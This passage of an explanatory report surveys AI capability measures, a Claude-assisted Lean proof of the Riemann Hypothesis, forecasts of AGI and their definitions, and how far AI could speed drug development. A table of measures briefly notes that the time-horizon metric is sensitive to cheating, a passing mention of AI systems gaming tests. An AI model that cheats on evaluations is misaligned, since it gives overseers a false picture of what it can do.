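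Naam is right that a horizon measured on tests overstates what AI can do at work. His case about the rate of growth is weaker, because it covers only a few months and the figures for lower success rates show faster growth since March. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved. If they now hand over harder work, the success rate understates the progress. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company for which METR found a doubling, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable detail.

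| Measure | Result | Who produced it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | METR | Unreliable for the longest tasks, and sensitive to cheating |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 (GPT-6 Astra), rising about 14 points a year | Epoch AI | Depends on what benchmarks can test |
| R&D Automation Index | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
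| Speed of Anthropic's progress | About twice the earlier pace | METR, using Anthropic's data | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | 46% completed | OpenAI | The mix of tasks may have changed |

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The most striking recent result is a single achievement rather than a trend. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. Primes become rarer among larger numbers at a predictable average rate. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are about 38 billion primes up to a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is only a million.

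Riemann stated the idea in terms of the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero. Apart from the negative even integers, every zero should be a complex number with real part 1/2, which would put them all on one vertical line. Mathematicians had tried to prove this for 167 years.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of its generalised version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He had worked on it with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Instead of a conventional paper, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic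 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They had checked four things:

1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts had examined carefully.
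2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof.

The third check matters because a long program could prove something that only looks like the hypothesis. The fourth guards against errors in Lean itself. Different people wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so they are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which means the code contains no hidden unproved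 assumption.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines. It proves the same theorems and passed the same kinds of checks, so more than 99% of the original code was unnecessary.

Alpöge also claimed that a written version of the proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and some outlets still repeat the figure. On 23 November he said the claim was a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The joke does not affect whether the Lean proof is valid.

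### What Alpöge contributed, and what nobody yet understands

Alpöge, a number theorist who studied at Princeton under the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava, chose the approach. It imitates the proof of a simpler relative of the Riemann Hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The mathematician Sergei Stepanov found an argument for that setting that uses a polynomial with repeated zeros, such as (x − 1)³, which has a triple zero at x = 1. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, and this limits how many solutions an equation can have.

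The difficulty was that whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he was trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified case and guided the work to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then proposed a long chain of theta lifts, constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift serves as one repeat, and for a sum over primes of length X the chain has about √X lifts. Alpöge says this would astonish other mathematicians, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

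They also built on earlier work by AI. Alpöge's timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that AI had already proved that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical line. Nobody can say how much Alpöge's guidance mattered without a comparison in which Claude works alone or with a less expert partner.

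Mathematicians understand the outline of the proof. Bartosz Naskręcki describes it in three parts in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The first part limits how far a certain sum over primes can drift in one direction. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would push the sum past that limit. The third uses a symmetry of the functions to rule out zeros on the left. The last two parts are well understood, and almost all the difficulty is in the first.

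Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with help from three AI systems, but it leaves much of the argument unexplained. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, which it does not prove. The Lean code contains the full argument, but nobody has yet turned all of it into mathematics that people can follow. There are longer reconstructions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, also written largely with AI, but no independent mathematician had fully reviewed them at the start of December, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

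James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, has said that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Kevin Buzzard says in Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) that mathematicians don't yet know why the theorem is true. This gap in understanding may close quickly. On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note on the proof's central idea, MeteoWeb reports. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its president says the rules date from before AI.

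### Whether raw intelligence is still the limit

Two days after the announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". His argument, reported in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, begins in late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did very well on a difficult mathematics contest for school students. He thinks the contest's hardest problems already needed more raw intelligence than everyday engineering or business. In his view, AI still lacked practical knowledge and the ability to act, and developers spent the next two years supplying them.

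He then applies the same reasoning to the Riemann Hypothesis. He argues that it is harder than the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every other field, including AI research, so models must be intelligent enough to automate AI research and improve themselves. He says the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*.

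Wang helps run a company that expects to spend at least $135 billion on infrastructure this year, so he has an interest in people believing AI is this powerful. But his essay does more than promote AI, since he also opposes handing society over to it and says this path is not inevitable.

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson replied that proving a conjecture is different from inventing a theory. Riemann had already posed the question, precisely enough for a computer to check the answer. A scientist trying to explain why people age, or why large neural networks work so well, has to decide which questions to ask and what would count as an explanation.

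The distinction is a good one, but people can use it to dismiss any achievement. Olle Häggström gives an example in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026). Less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told him that AI lacks real creativity because it has never posed a question as important as the Riemann Hypothesis. Häggström sees this as raising the standard after the fact, and almost no human mathematician would meet that standard either. The proof also seems to have needed new ideas. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude invented a chain of theta lifts that an expert found astonishing.

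Wang wrongly assumes that problems lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that solving the hardest one shows the ability to solve all the others. A great number theorist may be a poor manager or a mediocre biologist, and not only because they lack knowledge of those fields. Bostrom also defines superintelligence as exceeding people in virtually all domains, and one proof can't show that a system does this.

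Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws a narrower conclusion. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He adds that people had named the Riemann Hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so the problem wasn't chosen to suit the machine. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution around 2035, though Mowshowitz notes that many of them hadn't updated their predictions.

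### Success without an automatic check

Mathematics in Lean suits AI unusually well because software can check definitively whether each attempted proof is correct. An AI system can therefore try a huge number of approaches and discard the ones that fail. Developers can also use the results to train the system through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. This is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

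Newsroom America describes two tests of this kind from METR's November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two tests are a small sample, and a score of zero doesn't show how close the models came. Still, these are poor results for systems of the same generation as the one that helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and designing tests is an ordinary part of AI research.

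OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring the training of models and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing code for the systems that run the models. Code is usually easier to check automatically than an answer to a question, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain these differences. The size of the task and the amount of background knowledge it needs probably matter too.

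AI researchers can measure whether a new training method reaches the same result with less computing, though this may require an expensive experiment. That measurability supports Yudkowsky's concern, but choosing which methods to try depends more on judgement. According to iXBT, OpenAI's specialists said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people, although one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the models at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

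## What experts and forecasters expect

Forecasters who look at the same measurements disagree widely about when to expect AGI. Some expect it in 2027, while others put it in the second half of the century or later. Much of the gap comes from their different tests for when AGI has arrived.

### What each forecast counts as arrival

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also has superforecasters, who have predicted world events unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The panel's survey of April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

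1. It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
2. It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most panelists will agree such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

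This is a hard test to pass. An AI that surpassed nearly every programmer, lawyer and mathematician but remained a mediocre film editor would fail it. (In a footnote, the Institute describes AGI differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version demands higher quality but allows more exceptions.)

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Together, they gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060. AI Impacts, the group behind these surveys, published a fourth survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, before most of the progress described above.

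Metaculus asks two questions about AGI with different tests. Its "weakly general AI" must pass a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. Its "first general AI system" must pass a much harder Turing test and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed median dates of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general system. Each question had more than 1,700 forecasters. In 2020, Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in about 50 years, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

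The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred, distinguishes several milestones. An automated coder only has to replace programmers. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to do all of AI research well enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's November forecasts for the two stronger systems.

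The investor Nathan Benaich ends the predictions in his October 2026 *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so it's unclear how anyone could mark the prediction right or wrong. Benaich does grade his own predictions every year. Of his ten for the previous year, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

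| Who | When they answered | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if so |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
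| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |

### From a conditional median to a probability

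The expert panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The chance of that is 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. The same calculation gives 60% by 2065 and 20% by 2039. The chance by 2036, the end of the near-term period used here, must therefore be below 20%.

These figures are approximate, because the median of several products isn't generally the product of the medians. Suppose three panelists give AGI before 2100 chances of 50%, 80% and 95%, and give chances of 50%, 20% and 90% that it comes by 2050 if it comes before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 25%, 16% and about 86%, with a median of 25%. The correct method is to multiply each panelist's numbers first and then take the median.

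Even an approximate figure shows that the forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and not only because they use different definitions. Top-expert-dominating AI is roughly as demanding as the Institute's AGI, although it doesn't have to be on sale or meet a cost limit. Lifland and colleagues give it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the median expert gives the Institute's AGI about a 20% chance by 2039.

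### How the wording changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Their 50% date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job.

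At least one of these dates, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, must be badly wrong. Respondents may have answered differently about "occupations" because a job brings to mind responsibility, clients and colleagues. Quoting only one date leaves out a conflicting answer from the same survey.

The form of the question also affects the answers. A survey can ask for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing, or for the chance that it exists by a given year. In earlier surveys, AI researchers' answers to the second form implied later dates, so *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* combines answers to both.

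The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts have a different problem, because panelists are asked to predict what the panel will think. In 2025 the average expert predicted that, at the end of 2030, 23% of panelists would say AI had followed the fastest of three scenarios. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of that scenario, then corrected the wording after readers objected. A panelist could be certain that the scenario won't happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to say that it did.

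### Why one group moved its dates to 2027

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier within a year. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In August 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median estimate was about 2030. By 10 November, both thought 2027 was likely.

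A simple calculation from August shows how sensitive such dates are. The AI Futures Project looks at how much AI speeds up programmers, which it calls uplift. If AI makes them twice as fast, uplift is 2. The group assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an automated coder, which Kokotajlo puts at an uplift of 20. The waiting time is then:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂(19 / (uplift now − 1))

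Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. That gives about 21 months from August 2026. Other starting values from the group's discussion change the date by years:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | Mid-2027 |

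Two other methods, which extrapolate time horizons and company revenue, gave dates similar to the uplift method's. Kokotajlo found this encouraging. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and they admit they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

METR's report on Anthropic changed their minds in November. They read it as showing a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Under Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

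They then reran the model with many different settings and kept only the runs that matched the new estimate. In these runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, or later when they also required a slower pace in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of these extends the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

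Several of these methods depend on the same estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. At the low end of METR's range, the speedup from AI would be only about 1.24-fold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the report had several plausible interpretations.

The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models in September, and the group itself wants an industry-wide pause. A forecast that accounts for deliberate slowdowns should therefore give later dates.

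In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That seems more reasonable than treating 2027 as the likely date, given how much of the case depends on one company's data.

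### The mathematics that forecasters didn't expect

All the forecasts in the first table predate the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is still a useful test of forecasters, because some had made predictions about this kind of result. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the proof came about a year later.

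The result was a surprise, but the panel's forecast of 60% by 2040 didn't rule out success in 2026. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would be about 6% a year. Forecasters on Metaculus were further off, because as recently as July 2026 they expected a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis in the 2040s.

After the announcement, the chance on a betting market that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

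The proof should shift forecasts of AGI more if skill in mathematics carries over to other work. Williams says AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems while still struggling to plan a wedding. A weakness like that could delay AGI for years under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition.

### Superintelligence and its effects

Few of these forecasts are about superintelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 with a separate question about it. The experts surveyed expected superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI. If the gap were close to 30 years, even AGI in 2030 wouldn't lead to superintelligence by 2036.

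Lifland and colleagues expect a much shorter gap, because they think automated researchers will quickly build something better. In one of their simple models, superintelligence arrives in about a year if improvements in software alone can sustain an explosion. Whether they can is the disputed question about returns to research, so the short gap isn't independent evidence for an explosion. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

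The closest thing to a forecast of the Singularity is a Forecasting Research Institute question about AI's impact on society by 2040. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, in which level 8 is comparable to electricity, level 9 to agriculture and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

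Experts therefore take seriously the possibility that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, giving it about a one-in-three chance. But they give only about a one-in-nine chance to level 10, which best fits the change that Vinge and Kurzweil describe. The scale also measures the size of the impact, not whether people benefit, so human extinction would score very high.

When the Institute asked about benefits, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A positive effect could mean anything from modestly higher productivity to the end of most disease. None of the forecasts above gives a date for curing disease, controlling ageing or ending scarcity, so they can't directly support those promises.

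### Why some experts expect a longer wait

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence, but only with a different design from today's large language models. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, which the French publication Alliancy ran in September 2026, he calls these models "not a viable path" to that level. They learn mainly by predicting text, and he argues that this doesn't give them a good enough understanding of the physical world or the ability to plan in it.

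LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a model would have less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000 steps correctly. AI can avoid this when software checks every step, as with the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. The argument still applies where nobody can easily check each step, which includes much of what people do in the physical world.

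The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data, and that AI needs to combine them with explicit rules and logic. In September 2026 he disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, according to *AGI has arrived* in the newspaper Expansión. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, names him among the commentators who were surprised by the proof. Marcus can fairly reply that Claude worked with Lean, a system of explicit logic, which is close to the combination he recommends. But developers can already build such combinations, so the need for them gives little reason to expect a long delay.

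Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that AGI is about a decade away because today's agents still lack basic abilities, such as continuing to learn from their work as an employee does. TechBullion reported his view in early 2026, which puts his date at around 2036. That is much closer to Metaculus's forecast than to the expert panel's, though people often count him as a sceptic because company leaders give earlier dates.

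In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products, and they argue that each stage limits how fast the economy can change. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work as well as replace the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can kill people.

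Their argument has held up best because it doesn't depend on AI failing at any particular task. Altman's admission that he underestimated companies' inertia also supports it. The argument is a much weaker reason to doubt rapid progress inside AI companies, where the developers are also the users and can adopt a new tool the same day. It mainly concerns how soon the benefits would reach everyone else.

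### Who has been too slow, and who too fast

The expert panel has tended to underestimate recent progress. In the same survey, experts predicted the length of the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey began was 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. METR added a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

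*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has some stake in this conclusion, though he also criticises his own forecasts.

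These results are a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but they don't show by how much. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI, because one thinks benchmarks reveal less about real work. Forecasters also overestimated several benchmark scores in 2025, so they don't always underestimate progress.

Every group of forecasters has obvious weaknesses. AI researchers know the technology but rarely practise forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite problem. Company leaders see unreleased systems, but they also profit from excitement about them. People who join a forecasting site or write about AI timelines may do so because they already expect dramatic change. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had moved its estimates earlier in recent years, but that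 none had forecasts reliable enough to settle whether AGI will arrive before 2030.

If Todd's finding about company leaders also held over longer periods, what they predict could take up to three times as long as they say. Amodei's January 2026 estimate of one to two years would then put powerful AI between early 2027 and early 2032. But Todd's comparison covers only 18 months, and some leaders miss by more, as Musk did with his prediction for 2025.

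## Whether AI can end disease soon

None of these forecasters gave a date for the end of disease, so that promise depends on an argument about medicine. Hassabis has said only that AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so. Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before AI, describes how this could happen and how long it might take.

He also promises less than Hassabis does, since his forecast leaves some disease uncured. Within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, he expects doctors to be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, and he thinks cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more. He expects medicine to prevent most genetic disease and Alzheimer's, and to treat heart disease and diabetes much better than it does now. Some fast-evolving bacteria and rare cancers may resist treatment, and doctors may be unable to repair the damage that Alzheimer's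 has already done to a brain.

### Ten times as many discoveries

Amodei starts from the claim that a very small number of discoveries, about one a year, arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology. Many of them are broadly useful tools, such as CRISPR for editing genes, cheap genome sequencing, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove immune cells from the body and reprogram them to attack a disease.

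He then argues that more intelligence would produce these discoveries faster. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists, for example, had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects also often began small, so a lack of money can't have been the main obstacle.

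Powerful AI would in effect add a huge number of gifted biologists. Amodei stresses that the AI would do the whole job, including choosing experiments, directing laboratory robots or human staff, and inventing instruments. He guesses that discoveries would come at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

He thinks the limits on research in general, such as slow experiments, missing data and regulation, also apply to biology. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so he is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year. But he argues that many projects can run at the same time, and that better tools produce better data.

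The argument is weaker where it moves from discoveries to health. If big discoveries account for half of progress and the other half doesn't speed up, ten times as many discoveries make overall progress only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei avoids this problem by saying that nearly everything else in medicine follows from the big discoveries, which may be true, but the rest can take a long time to follow.

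His figure for cancer also goes beyond what his argument supports. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years, 87% in 100, and 95% in almost 150.

Another reason for caution is that better research tools don't guarantee that drugs become cheaper to develop. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, after adjusting for inflation, according to the review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Biologists' tools improved enormously during the same period. This trend is called Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. However, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved about 50 new drugs a year between 2018 and 2024, up from about 25 a year between 2000 and 2010, according to *The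 Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*.

Amodei knows that computing has disappointed biologists before. He replies that earlier systems only analysed data, whereas powerful AI would run the research.

### An enzyme system, and who found it

Anthropic has tried to make the kind of discovery Amodei describes. It formed a biology research group in spring 2026 and announced a first result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

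About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 to examine more closely, work that would have taken an expert weeks or months. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short DNA repeats, and biologists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat too. The row was beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein.

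Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic says Claude appears to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system. Its staff gave the initial instructions and carried out all the laboratory experiments. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Amodei told the UN Security Council that it might become a new way to edit genes, but he called the finding preliminary. Other scientists had not reviewed the paper when Anthropic released it.

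A researcher at the University of Copenhagen then questioned how independent the discovery was, saying in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. If the agents drew on that work, they retrieved a human discovery instead of making their own. But the agents didn't necessarily have access to what his team shared with Claude. Amodei also said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, so people may have been close to this discovery anyway.

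Sorting through 200,000 genes in a day is impressive, whoever deserves the credit, but it is weak evidence for faster cures because biologists still have to find out what the system does and whether it is useful in medicine. Amodei would reply that CRISPR took 25 years to put to use mostly because no one had the idea sooner, and that AI could shorten that kind of delay.

### From target to approved drug

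A new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (often a protein) that helps cause the disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. The compound then goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests safety and dosage in a small group. Phase II gives the first real indication of whether the drug works, and phase III tests that in a larger group of patients. If the results are good, the company applies to a regulator for approval.

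Most drugs fail during development. Citeline, a company that tracks drug development, calculated how often drugs passed each stage between 2014 and 2023. The last column applies these rates to 1,000 drugs entering phase I.

| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

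The overall success rate is 6.7%, down from 7.9% three years earlier. Citeline counts each pair of a drug and a disease, so a drug tested against two diseases counts twice.

Successful drugs take an average of 10.5 years to go from phase I to approval, according to BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association. Phases II and III typically take 6.7 years when one follows the other, according to *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*. That leaves nearly four years for phase I and the regulator's review.

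Clinical development isn't getting faster either. It took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), by an executive at IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The gaps between successive trials also grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

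### If discovery took no time

Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and ten to test in people. If AI cut the discovery time to zero, the process would still take ten years, making it only 1.3 times as fast. Trials limit the speedup, much as the fixed supply of chips limits AI research. If powerful AI arrived at the start of 2028 and immediately designed a perfect drug, patients would get it in 2038. By the same reckoning, a typical new drug reaching patients in 2036 is entering human trials about now.

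Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a large trial to tell whether it does more good than harm. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug twice as effective needs a quarter as many. Recruitment that now takes 16 months could then take four. If this happened in both phase II and phase III, it would save about two years.

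Researchers can also combine phases II and III. The HEALEY trial tests drugs for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, with about 160 patients for each drug and six months of follow-up. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses the trial's data to model a combined trial lasting 37 months (about 3.1 years) instead of 6.7 years.

Researchers can also save time by using a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In cancer trials, for example, they may measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long people live. If a surrogate shortened each of the two phases by 18 months, it would save three years. But a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient.

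| Change | Years of testing | A drug designed at the start of 2028 arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2038 |
| Twice the success rate in phase II | 10 | 2038, but half as many drugs fail for each one approved |
| A quarter as many patients in phases II and III | About 8 | 2036 |
| Surrogates that save 18 months in each of those phases | About 7 | 2035 |
| One combined trial instead of phases II and III | About 6.4 | 2034 |
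| Amodei's estimate for a drug that works very well | About 1 | 2029 |

These savings overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

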